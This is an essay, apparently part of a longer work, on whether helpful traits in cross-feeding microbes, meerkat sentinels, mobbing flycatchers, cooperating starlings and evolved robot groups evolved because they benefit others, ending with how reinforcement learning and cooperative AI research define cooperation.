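Many microbes cannot live without their neighbours. Only 40–65% of the bacterial species in the human gut make B vitamins, and the rest depend on vitamins from others. Microbiologists often call such dependence cooperation. Hesse and O’Brien (2024), in *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities*, argue that this label is often wrong. They use the selection definition. Reports of cooperation between species, they point out, typically show that one species helps another to grow, but not that selection favoured the helpful trait for that reason.

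Microbes are also the best organisms to search for that missing evidence, because researchers can remove a single gene, change which cells live side by side, and follow selection for hundreds of generations.

### Leaky products and lost genes

Cross-feeding, in which one microbe uses substances that another releases, can begin with a leak. Bacteria often make more of a substance than they can use. Many can't break down the surplus, so it leaks out, or they pump it out before it builds up and poisons them. Cells also spill their contents when they burst, and stress can make their membranes leakier.

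A microbe that finds a nutrient in its surroundings can save resources by no longer making it, and a single mutation that disables a gene may be enough to stop production. Hesse and O'Brien describe an experiment in which *Escherichia coli* evolved in a medium that contained amino acids. In fewer than 2,000 generations, some of the bacteria lost the ability to make their own amino acids and got them from the medium or from strains that still made them.

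Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012), in *The Black Queen Hypothesis*, proposed that gene loss of this kind can leave free-living microbes dependent on others. The name comes from the card game hearts, in which players usually try not to end up with the queen of spades. The queen stands for a useful function that takes resources to perform and whose benefits leak out to neighbours. Each population does best if another performs the function, and the last one to keep the gene has to keep performing it.

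Their original example was *Prochlorococcus*, a photosynthetic bacterium that is extremely abundant in the open ocean and has lost catalase, an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide. Morris and colleagues found it surprising that strains with such streamlined genomes survived this kind of chemical stress much less well than a related marine bacterium. Other microbes make up for the loss by destroying peroxide inside their own cells, which lowers its concentration in the water. Even competitors do this, according to *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress*. They benefit from protecting themselves, though they have no obvious reason to help *Prochlorococcus*.

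An invented example shows how the two types can coexist. Suppose making an enzyme reduces a cell's growth rate by 1 but protects it completely from a poison, so that producers always grow at a rate of 9. Non-producers grow at 6 without producers nearby, and their rate rises steadily towards 10 as producers become more common. When 90% of cells are producers, non-producers grow at 9.6 and spread. When only half are producers, non-producers grow at 8 and decline. The population settles at three producers to one non-producer, where both grow at 9. The producers gain nothing by protecting the others, so the protection is a by-product.

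Which population performs a shared function may depend on which needs it more. Hesse and O'Brien report an experiment by Adkins-Jablonsky and colleagues on two types of *E. coli* that were genetically identical except for the mutations that made one live on the sugar mannose and the other on galactose. Both carried a gene for an enzyme that destroys the antibiotic ampicillin. In 15 of 18 evolving populations, the galactose type became susceptible to ampicillin and relied on the mannose type, which stayed resistant throughout. A result this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if both types were equally likely to become dependent. The mannose type kept the gene because of its own need, since it had less natural resistance and therefore more to lose by giving up the enzyme.

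Losing a gene is not always an advantage. *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* describes individual *E. coli* mutants that could not make an amino acid and lived among cells that could. The neighbours leaked so little of it that the mutants grew poorly, and clusters of mutants soon used up what there was. The mutants had an advantage only when the researchers added amino acids or when leakage passed a threshold.

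Whether releasing a product counts as cooperation or as a by-product benefit can also depend on the recipient. Bacteria that release siderophores may be cooperating with their clonemates, but Hesse and O'Brien argue that the gain to other species that pick up the same molecules is incidental.

### Mutual benefit without a shared history

In *Prevalent emergence of reciprocity among cross-feeding bacteria*, Giri, Yousif and colleagues (2022) tested how often two species benefit each other by accident. They used two strains of *E. coli* and two of *Acinetobacter baylyi*, each unable to make one amino acid, either histidine or tryptophan. They paired each strain with possible donors from 25 species that could make both amino acids and had not evolved alongside it.

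The dependent strain grew in 63 of the 100 pairings. For these, Giri and colleagues compared the donor's growth over 24 hours with the dependent strain to its growth alone. In 240 trials, the donor grew better with the dependent strain 40% of the time, about equally well 35% of the time and worse 25% of the time. The 40% leaves out the pairings in which the dependent strain did not grow. If we include them, both strains benefited in roughly a quarter of trials.

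Neither partner could have evolved to help the other, so these mutual benefits were all accidental. Normal *A. baylyi* helped donors even more than the dependent strains did, so the benefits did not come from the missing genes. Giri and colleagues suspected the recipients were releasing something useful, but liquid from the recipients' cultures did not improve the donors' growth, and the mechanism remains unknown.

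The experiment is good evidence that when two species grow better together, biologists should not infer that selection favoured either for helping the other. However, it measured one day's growth in a laboratory rather than lifetime fitness, and other surveys of bacteria have found positive interactions to be rare.

### From waste to costly help

By-products can nevertheless lead to cooperation. Hesse and O'Brien describe a sequence that starts with two types of microbe, each releasing two products that it needs itself. One type loses the gene for the first product and comes to depend on its partner for it. The partner then loses the gene for the second product, so each depends on the other. Both still release only what they would release anyway. Cooperation begins when each makes more than it needs because feeding its partner better brings more in return, as in West and colleagues' thought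 experiment about two bacteria.

Harcombe (2010), in *Novel cooperation experimentally evolved between species*, produced this last step in the laboratory, in one of two partner species. He grew *Salmonella enterica* with a strain of *E. coli* that could not make the amino acid methionine. Their only sugar was lactose, which only *E. coli* could use. *Salmonella* could live on the waste, such as acetate, that *E. coli* released as it fed. At first *Salmonella* released too little methionine to keep *E. coli* growing, but it evolved to release more, to its own detriment.

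The methionine release disappeared when *Salmonella* no longer fed on *E. coli*'s waste, and also when there was no spatial structure to keep cells close to the neighbours they feed. When everything mixes freely, methionine still benefits *E. coli*, but the extra waste feeds all the *Salmonella* cells, including those that released no methionine. Harcombe had therefore varied whether helping *E. coli* brought a return to the cells that helped, and selection favoured the release only when there was a return. This is strong evidence that selection favoured the release because it helped *E. coli*.

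Douglas, Chubiz and colleagues (2017) explain in *Identification of the potentiating mutations and synergistic epistasis* that Harcombe could not get *Salmonella* to release enough methionine just by selecting for growth with *E. coli*, so he first selected cells that could survive ethionine, a poison that resembles methionine. Douglas and colleagues traced the survivors' resistance to mutations affecting *metJ*, a gene that holds back methionine production. The survivors could support *E. coli* only after a second mutation, in the gene *metA*, arose when they grew with *E. coli* on a solid surface, and this mutation was not enough without the first.

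Douglas and colleagues also tried to evolve methionine release directly from ordinary *Salmonella*. Six attempts lasting three to five days failed. A seventh, which ran for eight weeks, produced one strain that released methionine because of a mutation in a different gene, but it grew very slowly.

Most of the loss of growth in the two-step strains came from the *metJ* mutations, which selection had favoured because they helped the cells survive a poison. In Gould and Vrba's terms, these mutations were exaptations for feeding *E. coli*. Only the *metA* mutations spread because *E. coli* benefited, so selection for helping explains the final step but not everything that made it possible.

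*E. coli* was still giving only waste in return, but in 2018 Harcombe and colleagues reported that it too had evolved to help at a loss to itself. Lerminiaux, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) summarise the experiment in *Lysis of Escherichia coli by colicin Ib contributes to bacterial cross-feeding*. *E. coli* evolved with *Salmonella* for about 280 generations, lost the use of the gene *galK*, and exported galactose. *E. coli* needs *galK* to feed on galactose, which makes up half of each lactose molecule. A cell that exports galactose gives up a lot of food, but well-fed *Salmonella* nearby can supply it with methionine.

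Lerminiaux and colleagues' own experiments show that the same two species can also cross-feed when one kills the other. One strain of *Salmonella* makes a toxin that kills *E. coli*, and the dying cells spill an enzyme that splits lactose into sugars that *Salmonella* can eat. The *Salmonella* population grew more than 600-fold, while *E. coli* reached only about a hundredth of the numbers it reached alone. Connor would call this benefit extracted, and the dying *E. coli* are not cooperating.

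*Obligate mutualistic cooperation limits evolvability* describes how Preussger and colleagues repeatedly grew two strains of *E. coli* together, one unable to make tryptophan and the other unable to make tyrosine. The strains evolved to produce more of the amino acids they exchanged. When the researchers grew each strain alone and supplied the amino acid it lacked, it did not evolve this increase, so the increase depended on the exchange and was not just a result of adapting to life in the laboratory. The strains grown together formed clusters, where a cell that fed its partner soon got more back.

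Microbes that help their partners may often get too little back for costly help to evolve. According to *Data for limited partner feedback constrains the evolution of active mutualism*, theories of costly exchange assume that helping a partner grow faster brings more food back to the helper. The researchers tested this assumption by tracking individual cells, and they consider limited feedback an obstacle to the evolution of such help.

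Partners can also evolve to depend less on each other. *Coevolution of marine phytoplankton and Alteromonas bacteria* followed *Prochlorococcus* and *Alteromonas*, one of the bacteria that protect it from peroxide. *Prochlorococcus* became better at surviving alone, and *Alteromonas* became worse at protecting it. The researchers had expected *Alteromonas* to improve at high levels of carbon dioxide, where it was a poor protector from the start, but the two became more independent instead. This is unsurprising if the protection was only a by-product.

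### Growing producers apart and together

In West and Griffin's test for cooperation, producers of a shared product should outgrow non-producers when the two strains are grown separately, but lose to them when the strains are mixed. If both predictions hold, the product benefits the cells around the producer, and making it puts the producer at a disadvantage to neighbours that don't make it.

To see what the test can miss, suppose cells grow at a rate of 10 without a product, and making the product lowers that rate by 1. In the first row of the table, the product adds 3 to the growth rate of producers grown separately from non-producers. In an equal mixture of the two, half as much product is available, so every cell gains 1.5. In the second row, a producer keeps 2 of the benefit and shares the remaining 1. In the third, the "product" is ordinary waste, and failing to release it would lower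 a cell's growth rate by 3. In the last, the product feeds another species, which is absent from the culture.

| What the cells release | Apart: producer, non-producer | Together: producer, non-producer | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product that all nearby cells share | 12, 10 | 10.5, 11.5 | Yes |
| A product that mainly benefits its producer | 12, 10 | 11.5, 10.5 | No |
| Waste | 10, 7 | 10, 7 | No |
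| Costly food for an absent species | 9, 10 | 9, 10 | No |

Two species that feed on each other's waste would both fail the test, which is correct under the selection definition. But because the test compares two strains of one species, it would not show that both species gain. Researchers can detect this mutual benefit only by growing the two species together and apart, as Giri and colleagues did.

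The last row is more worrying. *Salmonella*'s release of methionine is one of the clearest cases of help that evolved because it benefited another species, yet it would fail in the same way if *E. coli* were absent. Researchers can avoid this mistake by including the partner species, but they still need a strain that doesn't help as a baseline. Hesse and O'Brien note that this makes cooperation between natural strains difficult to test.

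A by-product can also pass the test. In the earlier example of the poison, producers grow at 9 and non-producers at 6 when they are apart. In a mixture with 90% producers, the non-producers do better, so the enzyme passes both parts of the test even though producers keep it only because it protects them. Repeating the test with fewer producers would reveal this, because producers do better when they make up half the mixture. Producers of the fully shared product in the table lose in every mixture. That product can persist only if its benefits go mainly to other producers, usually relatives, or bring some other return. Experiments that vary relatedness are therefore better evidence of what maintains a trait than a single mixed culture.

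### The dispute over pyoverdin

Pyoverdin, a siderophore made by *Pseudomonas* bacteria, is one of the best-studied supposed examples of microbial cooperation. In *Exploring the sociobiology of pyoverdin-producing Pseudomonas*, Zhang and Rainey (2013) let non-producing mutants evolve from bacteria that made pyoverdin, then measured the mutants' growth and fitness in the environment where they had evolved. The results fit poorly with the predictions of social evolution theory, and they questioned whether pyoverdin is a social trait in general. Bacteria may stop making it because they have no use for it, rather than because they can exploit their neighbours' supply.

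Kümmerli and Ross-Gillespie (2014), in *Explaining the sociobiology of pyoverdin producing Pseudomonas*, objected to Zhang and Rainey's experiments and reasoning, and thought the two had misunderstood the theory. Rainey, Desprat and colleagues rejected these criticisms in *Microbes are not bound by sociobiology*. They complained that researchers had paid so little attention to other explanations that many studies of microbial cooperation were "self-confirming".

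The two explanations make different predictions. If non-producers win only by exploiting producers, they should do better than producers in a mixture but worse alone. If the cells don't need pyoverdin, non-producers should do better in both cases, because they don't use resources to make it. West and Griffin advise testing a product where cells need it, which is sensible for finding out whether it can be cooperative. But a researcher who tests pyoverdin only where iron is scarce can't discover that a population living with plenty of iron lost it through disuse.

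There is good evidence of exploitation in some natural settings. In the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, strains that stop making siderophores can still take them up. West and Griffin report that they lose this ability only after all the other strains have stopped making siderophores too. This suggests that they were using siderophores made by other strains, since otherwise they could have lost the ability earlier. *Cheating and resistance to cheating in natural populations* (Bruce, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) also describes exploitation of pyoverdin producers in wild *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Zhang and Rainey's doubts therefore seem to justify caution about generalising, but not the conclusion that pyoverdin is never cooperative.

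### Mutations that benefit a stinkbug

Selection for helping is hardest to identify when a single mutation makes a microbe useful. The stinkbug *Plautia stali* normally depends on a gut bacterium. More than 70% of young insects reach adulthood with that bacterium, compared with only 5–10% with ordinary *E. coli* and none without bacteria. In *Single mutation makes Escherichia coli an insect mutualist*, Koga, Moriyama and colleagues (2022) tried to evolve *E. coli* that would support the insect better.

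The researchers used a strain of *E. coli* with a greatly increased mutation rate and fed it to newly hatched insects. In each generation, they took bacteria from one adult female and fed them to the next batch of young. In 7 lines they chose the first female to reach adulthood, and in 12 others they chose the greenest, because healthy insects are green and those with ordinary *E. coli* are small and brown. Two lines improved strikingly, one in the second generation and the other in the seventh. The researchers found a mutation in each, and both mutations disrupted the same system for switching between food sources. Either mutation alone made ordinary *E. coli* beneficial to the insects.

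The researchers were selecting for *E. coli* that helped its insect host, so we can't conclude that it became helpful by accident. Bacteria reached the next generation only if their host did well, so helping the insect benefited the bacteria through the experimenters' selection. The mutations may also have helped the bacteria directly. Koga and colleagues suggest that *E. coli* packed into the insect's gut wastes resources by switching on genes for using foods that aren't there, and that the mutations prevent this. Bacteria with the mutation could then have spread within an insect whether or not they helped it. Passing on bacteria from randomly chosen adults would reduce the selection for helping but not remove it, because bacteria whose hosts all died young would still be lost.

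*Disruption of methionine synthesis repressor makes Escherichia coli mutualistic to host stinkbug* (Wang, Koga and colleagues, 2026) involved no such selection. Insects with their natural gut bacterium had about ten times as much methionine as those with *E. coli*, so the researchers deleted the repressor gene *metJ* from *E. coli* to make it produce more. More of the insects with the modified bacterium reached adulthood, but they were no larger or greener and laid no more eggs.

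*metJ* also mutated in Harcombe's *Salmonella*, where selection favoured the mutation because it protected the bacteria from a poison. Wang and colleagues, however, chose the deletion for its likely effect on the insect. Natural selection played no part in producing the altered *E. coli*, so its help does not yet meet the selection definition. It could in future, because stinkbugs pass gut bacteria to their young by smearing them on their eggs, so bacteria that keep more hosts alive could leave more descendants.

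## Animals whose self-serving behaviour helps their group

Bacteria evolve fast enough for researchers to watch selection favour a helpful trait or remove it. Meerkats and starlings evolve too slowly for this, so biologists have to use the animals' current behaviour to infer why it evolved.

The main test is whether an animal's behaviour changes with the recipient's need or past behaviour while the animal's own gain stays the same. This test comes from the model of two animals that share a burrow, in which the neighbour's gain affects the favoured amount of digging only if part of it comes back to the digger. When part of it does, selection can favour animals that dig more on days when the neighbour benefits more, or that help only neighbours likely to return something. Selection favours neither adjustment if the digger gets nothing back.

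An experiment on great tits in Latvia comes close to this design. Krama (2007), in *Mobbing behaviour in birds*, describes how researchers caught adult males in a baited trap in winter, released them after a few seconds and noted whether they gave alarm calls. The males had the same fright each time, but different birds were nearby. All 24 males called when their mates were nearby, and all called when young members of their flock were. Only four called when they were alone. At a feeder in town, few called among unfamiliar great tits, although all 14 males tested there with their mates did. If the calls served only to tell a predator that the bird had seen it, they should not depend on who else was listening. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers tested the lone males at dawn, before other birds arrived.

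### Meerkats on guard

Meerkats dig for insects and other small animals, and can't see predators while digging. About half the time a group is foraging, one member climbs a mound or tree and keeps watch, as Short (2021) explains in *Guarding Behavior in Meerkats*. This sentinel calls continuously while on duty, and the others spend less time looking around. If it sees a predator, it gives an alarm call and the group runs for its burrows. The sentinel goes without food while on watch, so it seems to be making a sacrifice for the group.

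In 1999, Tim Clutton-Brock and colleagues argued that guarding mainly protects the guard. In more than 2,000 hours of observation, they saw no predator attack a meerkat on raised guard. Guards were usually the first to notice a predator, and they stayed closer to a bolt-hole than foraging animals did. Tatalovic (2010), in *Evolution of raised guarding behavior in meerkats, Suricata suricatta*, adds that solitary meerkats spent about as much time on guard as group members, though they had nobody else to protect. Males that had joined a group also guarded, though they were unrelated to its other members.

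Clutton-Brock and colleagues also fed some of the animals 25 grams of hard-boiled egg. They compared how much ten meerkats guarded on a day with egg and on five earlier days without it. In six groups, they fed half the helpers every day for 30 days but not the other half. Fed animals guarded about three times as often. Meerkats also went on guard almost twice as often when no other animal was guarding. Both results fit a model by the biologist Peter Bednekoff, in which guarding is the best thing a well-fed animal can do for itself if no other animal is on guard. The safety of the rest of the group is then a by-product.

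The egg experiment is good evidence that missed meals are an important drawback of guarding, but it can't show whom guarding is for. A fed meerkat loses less by spending an hour on guard, so it should guard more whether selection favours guarding for the guard's own safety, for the group's or for both. The solitary animals are more informative because they show that guarding can be worthwhile without a recipient, but they don't show that recipients make no difference. A meerkat in a group can rely on its companions' lookout for part of the day, so if it were guarding only for itself, we might expect it to guard less than a solitary animal.

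Meerkats' turn-taking doesn't settle the matter either. Pilgrim, Bate and colleagues (2026), in *Many-eyes and sentinels in selfish and cooperative groups*, modelled groups in which each animal bears the loss from its own watching and all benefit from the total. They found that whether a group has sentinels depends on how an animal's losses grow as it watches more. Suppose a group needs 4 units of watching, and an animal loses 3 by climbing a tree and 0.5 for each unit it watches from there. One animal that does all the watching loses 5, whereas two that share it lose 4 each. On open ground, with nothing to climb, an animal's losses may instead rise steeply as it gives up more feeding time. If an animal loses *v*²/2 by watching *v* units, a lone watcher loses 8 and two that share the work lose only 2 each.

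A group whose members aim for the highest average payoff therefore uses a sentinel where there is a tree, and shares the watching where there isn't. Selfish animals end up with the same arrangement. An animal already in the tree loses little by watching a bit more, but one on the ground would have to climb first, so it leaves the watching to the animal in the tree. When Pilgrim and colleagues made watching less of a burden for well-fed animals, the animals also took turns without coordinating. A sentinel stayed on duty until it grew hungry, and a better-fed animal then replaced it.

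Meerkats don't share guard duty evenly. *Experience of the signaller explains the use of social versus personal information* reports that an individual's share of its group's guarding can range from 1% to 53%, depending partly on sex, rank and daily weight gain. This fits better with the idea that meerkats guard when they can spare the effort than with the idea that they exchange equal shifts.

Santema and Clutton-Brock (2013), in *Meerkat helpers increase sentinel behaviour and bipedal vigilance*, tested whether guarding depends on what the recipients need. They watched helpers just before and just after a litter of pups began joining the group's foraging trips. Pups are presumably less able to look after themselves, so a lookout should be worth more to them. Both male and female helpers were more likely to go on guard once the pups had joined. Females also stood on their hind legs more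 often to look around, and found less food. Santema and Clutton-Brock concluded that guarding is a form of cooperation, by which they meant that selection favours it partly because it benefits others.

This doesn't overturn the earlier finding, which Clutton-Brock had also helped to make. An animal in the burrow model may dig for three hours for its own sake and a fourth because its neighbour benefits. Similarly, a meerkat may guard mainly for its own safety and guard somewhat more when there are pups to protect. *Research suggests meerkat predator-scanning behaviour is altruistic*, the University of Cambridge's press release about the later study, overstates the evidence in its title. The females found less food for a time, but nobody showed that they lost fitness over their lifetimes. They may have gained later from living in a larger group.

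It's also uncertain whether the helpers' own gain stayed the same. Pups might attract predators or slow the group down, which would give helpers reason to watch more carefully for their own sake. Comparing helpers related to the pups with males from other groups could test this. Both would face the same danger, but only the relatives would gain through kin selection. If the relatives increased their guarding more, danger alone could not explain it. An equal increase would be harder to interpret, because unrelated males may also benefit when pups survive and enlarge the group.

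Guarding may also need more than one explanation. Keeping watch may be mostly self-serving, but Tatalovic notes that the guard's alarm calls, and the calls that announce it is on duty, are unlikely to have evolved through direct benefits to the guard. A meerkat protecting only itself could keep watch in silence.

### Helping a neighbour to mob an owl

Small birds often gather round a predator, calling loudly and diving at it until it leaves. This behaviour, called mobbing, can be dangerous. Krama and her colleagues put quail eggs in pairs of nestboxes and played the mobbing calls of pied flycatchers from one box in each pair. Predators robbed 13 of the boxes with calls and only one of the silent boxes. Pine martens, which hunt partly by sound, were the main suspects.

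Flycatchers help to mob predators at their neighbours' nests. To find out why, Indrikis Krams and colleagues placed a stuffed owl at one of two neighbouring nests for 15 minutes. In 17 cases, they first caught the pair from the other nest so that it could not help, and played recordings of its alarm calls so that its absence would be noticeable. An hour later, after releasing the pair, they moved the owl to its nest. The neighbours came to help in only four of these cases. In 17 other cases the researchers caught no birds, and all the neighbours helped at each other's nests.

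A larger experiment used 32 groups of three nests, about 50 metres apart. The researchers first put an owl at the nest of one pair, A. They had caught pair B, so it could not help, but pair C always did. An hour later the researchers put owls at the nests of B and C at the same time, and A helped C but not B. Being caught might have changed B's mobbing in a way that kept other birds away, so the researchers tested 16 more groups with the second owl only at B's nest. A still stayed away, but C almost always came, so B's mobbing could evidently still attract help.

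In 2008 David Wheatcroft and Trevor Price presented these results as evidence of reciprocity. The following year, Andrew Russell and Jonathan Wright argued that by-product mutualism explained them more simply. An owl hunts over an area much larger than a flycatcher's territory, so an owl at a neighbour's nest also threatens the helper's own. When C first helped A, it may just have been protecting its own young. Later, A knew from experience that C would mob alongside it, and mobbing together is safer and more likely to succeed. A had no such experience of B, so it may have expected to face the owl alone. If so, A stood to gain less at B's nest than at C's.

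Wheatcroft and Krams replied that A had no need to guess. Pair B always mobbed the owl at its own nest, and the birds nearby could tell. A would therefore not have been mobbing alone, and should have joined in if helping served only to drive the owl away.

This is a good answer to Russell and Wright's explanation of why A refused, but not to their point about C's first visit. Reciprocity requires the first favour to leave the helper worse off, at least for a time. Krama's nestbox experiments show that mobbing calls mainly endanger the nest where the birds are calling. The researchers used pairs of boxes 70–85 metres apart, playing calls for 15 minutes at one box and 2 minutes at the other. Martens robbed 22 of the boxes with the longer playback and one of those with the shorter. A flycatcher that mobs at its neighbour's nest may therefore put the neighbour's young at more risk than its own.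 Nobody seems to have measured what the visitor loses by helping.

The distance between nests also matters. In *You mob my owl, I'll mob yours*, Krama, Vrublevska and colleagues (2012) found that flycatchers nesting 20–24 metres apart always helped each other. They called this by-product mutualism, and concluded that tit-for-tat also occurs in the species as a separate behaviour. An owl so close to a bird's own nest is probably reason enough to mob it, and a bird that gains enough from mobbing should help every time, whether or not it also gets something back from its neighbour. The neighbour's benefit could therefore still have contributed to selection for helping, even though the birds always helped.

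Leimar and McNamara doubt that reciprocity explains mobbing. A bird that joins a mob runs less risk than the one that starts it, and gains more if a large mob drives the predator off. The birds that join also often belong to other species, so reciprocity would require them to keep track of a surprisingly wide range of partners.

Krama thinks that birds may do this once they have got to know each other. Early in the breeding season, she and Krams showed a stuffed owl to chaffinches in 24 areas. Chaffinches among year-round residents mobbed it vigorously, while those among recently arrived migrants did little or nothing. A week later, the chaffinches among migrants mobbed more than they had before. More than half the local birds joined in whenever chaffinches mobbed, so a real shortage of support can't explain the early difference. The chaffinches may still have been less sure of support from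 strangers, which is much like Russell and Wright's explanation of the flycatchers. Carter (2014) observes in *The reciprocity controversy* that biologists have disputed every claim of reciprocity in animals, including those about flycatchers.

### Blue jays with fixed payoffs

Researchers can only estimate what a wild bird gains by helping, but in a laboratory they can set the gain themselves. Kevin Clements and David Stephens did this in 1995 with pairs of captive blue jays, whose choices determined how much food each bird received. The jays failed to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but they did cooperate when cooperating got a jay more food whatever its partner did. The partner's food was then a by-product, because each jay was choosing the option that gave it the most food.

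In 2002 Stephens and colleagues found that jays could keep cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma if their partner reciprocated and the food built up over several rounds before the birds could eat it. If either condition was missing, cooperation declined. The jays could therefore respond to a partner's conduct, but not when they could immediately eat the reward for refusing to cooperate.

Rats have given similar results. Leimar and McNamara report that rats mostly stop cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one study, both rats cooperated in almost half the rounds, but their choices did not follow tit-for-tat.

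These experiments control the actor's gain much better than field studies do, but the gain is food rather than fitness, and the animals learn what to do during the experiment. A jay that learns to cooperate may be using a general ability that selection favoured because it helps jays find food. Its choices would then be weak evidence of whether selection has ever favoured helping other jays.

### Starlings that return help years later

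Superb starlings may also respond to how a partner has behaved, but over years instead of an hour. Earl and colleagues found that helpers favour particular unrelated birds, and that starlings often switch between breeding and helping. Of the 329 starlings with complete life records, 73% changed roles more than once. Biologists had generally assumed that helpers in such species become breeders permanently, which would leave them few chances to return a favour. The average gap between giving help and receiving it was 272 days.

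Earl and colleagues checked several other explanations. Almost half the reciprocating pairs were of the same sex, so birds can't have been helping only to win a future mate. They also tested whether starlings simply gave more help when their group as a whole had given them more, but help from a particular partner was a much better predictor. Three breeding seasons of data were enough to show that helpers favoured relatives, but detecting reciprocal helping took at least 27.

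However, the main analysis counted a pair as reciprocating if help had gone both ways at any time during the study. It therefore shows that help tends to go both ways within certain pairs, but not that a starling helps *because* it has received help. Two birds that valued each other's company for some other reason might show the same pattern.

Earl and colleagues also think pseudo-reciprocity is hard to rule out, in starlings and in every other supposed case of reciprocity. A helper might gain by-products such as access to a mate, a breeding position or food, and biologists can always think of more. Earl and colleagues don't reject reciprocity for this reason, but think it more useful to ask how much reciprocity and pseudo-reciprocity each contribute.

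Under the selection definition, help given for either reason is cooperation, so it matters little which of the two applies. The dispute over flycatchers matters more, because Russell and Wright's alternative explanation was that a bird joins a mob for its own benefit and its neighbour benefits incidentally.

Some of the starlings that help at the nest can't get the same help in return. Females that stay in the group where they hatched never breed there, so they have no chicks there for others to feed. Yet 55% of the help researchers saw them give went to non-relatives. Earl and colleagues suggest that these females benefit in other ways, such as by living in a larger group.

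Earl and colleagues propose using recordings to test whether receiving help makes a bird more helpful. Other researchers have used recordings with dwarf mongooses, playing calls that made it seem as if particular animals had spent more time on lookout. The rest of the group groomed those animals more later that day, even though the recordings had changed only what they appeared to have done for the group. The experiment also suggests that a mongoose on guard gets a benefit from its companions in addition to keeping itself safe.

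### What a response to the recipient can prove

If an animal helps more when the recipient benefits more, while its own gain stays the same, that gain can't fully explain its behaviour. The great tits' alarm calls are a fairly clear example. But this conclusion concerns only how the animal behaves today. To conclude that selection favoured the behaviour because it benefits the recipient, biologists also need evidence that helping brings a return, for example through kinship or repeated meetings.

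Without such evidence, the response may have evolved for another reason. Earl and colleagues mention a hypothesis that birds learn who their relatives are from who feeds chicks at the nest. A bird could then mistake an unrelated helper for a relative and help it later. Birds would be helping those who had helped them, as reciprocity predicts, but selection might have favoured the response only because it usually directs help to relatives. The help would still have evolved because it benefits others, but those others would be relatives rather than the unrelated birds that now receive some of it.

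A failure to respond is weaker evidence, because an animal can adjust its help only if it can detect what the recipient needs, and selection will not favour adjusting if the need rarely changes. Suppose meerkats had always lived with pups and guarded for the same part of every day. Some of that guarding might have evolved because it kept the pups alive, but watching the guards would not reveal this.

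## Artificial agents shaped by a training objective

If training is enough like natural selection, the selection definition should be easier to apply to artificial agents than to animals. Researchers can look up what the training rewarded, and they can repeat the training with one thing changed. They can't rerun the evolution of meerkats without pups to see whether meerkats would guard less.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical score called a reward. Training then adjusts the agent so that actions leading to higher rewards become more likely. The agent is usually a neural network, and the training procedure is usually gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's connections in the direction that improves the score. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call gradient descent on a training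 objective the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful AI systems.

Training has been compared both to natural selection and to the development of a single organism. In the second comparison, evolution corresponds to the choices that developers, users and regulators make about which models to use, copy or ban. Both comparisons are partly right. Like natural selection, training makes successful behaviour more common, but it often does so by changing one network many times, with no population of competitors and no offspring. Training also has an objective that somebody chose, unlike natural selection, so a designer can decide to reward an agent for another agent's success.

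West and colleagues wrote their definition for natural selection. The natural way to extend it to training is to replace fitness with reward. A trained behaviour is then cooperation if it benefits another agent and training favoured it at least partly because of that benefit.

### Evolved robots

Some artificial agents do evolve in populations. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes robots whose artificial genomes set the connection strengths in a small neural network, which controls how each robot responds to what it senses. The first genomes are random. Researchers copy the genomes of the robots that score best, recombine them in pairs, add random mutations and test the next generation. They often do this in simulation, and in the experiments the paper describes, real robots with the evolved genomes behaved as the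 simulated ones had.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, used this method to study an incidental benefit. They simulated groups of ten robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source, which looked the same except at very close range. Robots gained points for time near the food and lost points for time near the poison. They could give off blue light, which other robots could see.

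In the first experiment, every robot's light came on at random half the time. The robots soon evolved to find the food and stay there, so the area around the food became brighter than the rest of the arena. Within about ten generations, they had evolved to approach blue light. A robot that stayed at the food earned points for itself, and its light incidentally showed the others where to go.

This help harmed the robot that gave it, because only eight of the ten robots could feed at once. In a second experiment, Mitri and colleagues also let the robots' use of the light evolve. The light became more informative until generation 16, then much less informative over the next 30 generations, as robots evolved to shine less near food. This resembles the burrow model when the neighbour is a rival, where selection reduces digging because digging benefits the neighbour.

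The robots' light never became completely uninformative. As it became a poorer guide to food, robots responded to it less, so shining near food became less of a disadvantage. Selection against shining there weakened until new mutations balanced it. In the last ten of the 500 generations, 61.5% of robots never shone near food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. An observer might think a robot in the second group was cooperating, when selection had only failed to remove the behavior.

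In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) studied sharing in simulated groups of eight robots that pushed food items to a wall. A robot could keep the reward of *c* for an item or give it up so that the other seven could divide a reward of *b*. The researchers varied relatedness by changing the number of clones in each group. They tested five levels of relatedness with five ratios of *c* to *b*, and evolved 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations.

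Sharing became common whenever *r* was greater than *c*/*b*, as Hamilton's rule predicts. For example, it became common when relatedness was 0.75 and *c*/*b* was 0.25, but not when these values were swapped. When *r* equalled *c*/*b*, selection favoured neither sharing nor keeping, and the populations varied widely. A robot that shared got nothing for that item, so both definitions count sharing as cooperation. The experiment is especially good evidence of why sharing evolved, because the researchers set the costs and benefits themselves.

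Floreano and Keller describe an earlier experiment that bears more directly on the dispute. Groups of ten robots could push large tokens, which needed at least two robots, or small tokens, which one robot could push alone. Each large token delivered earned every robot in the group a point, while each small one earned a point only for the robot that pushed it. With only large tokens in the arena, the robots evolved to push them together. When the arena also held small tokens, unrelated robots pushed those instead, but clones mainly pushed the large ones.

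Floreano and Keller call an act cooperation if it raises the fitness of both the helper and the recipient, so pushing a large token together qualifies. The group's gain was clearly a reason for clones to push large tokens. It seems not to have been a reason for unrelated robots, because they gave up the large tokens when they could earn the same point more easily.

### How AI researchers define cooperation

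The field of cooperative AI studies how AI can help people and machines cooperate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes problems of cooperation as those in which agents seek ways to improve their joint welfare. It takes the agents' basic preferences as given and largely leaves the problem of giving machines the right preferences to other fields. The word "seek" may suggest that the agents have a purpose, but the description applies however they came to have it.

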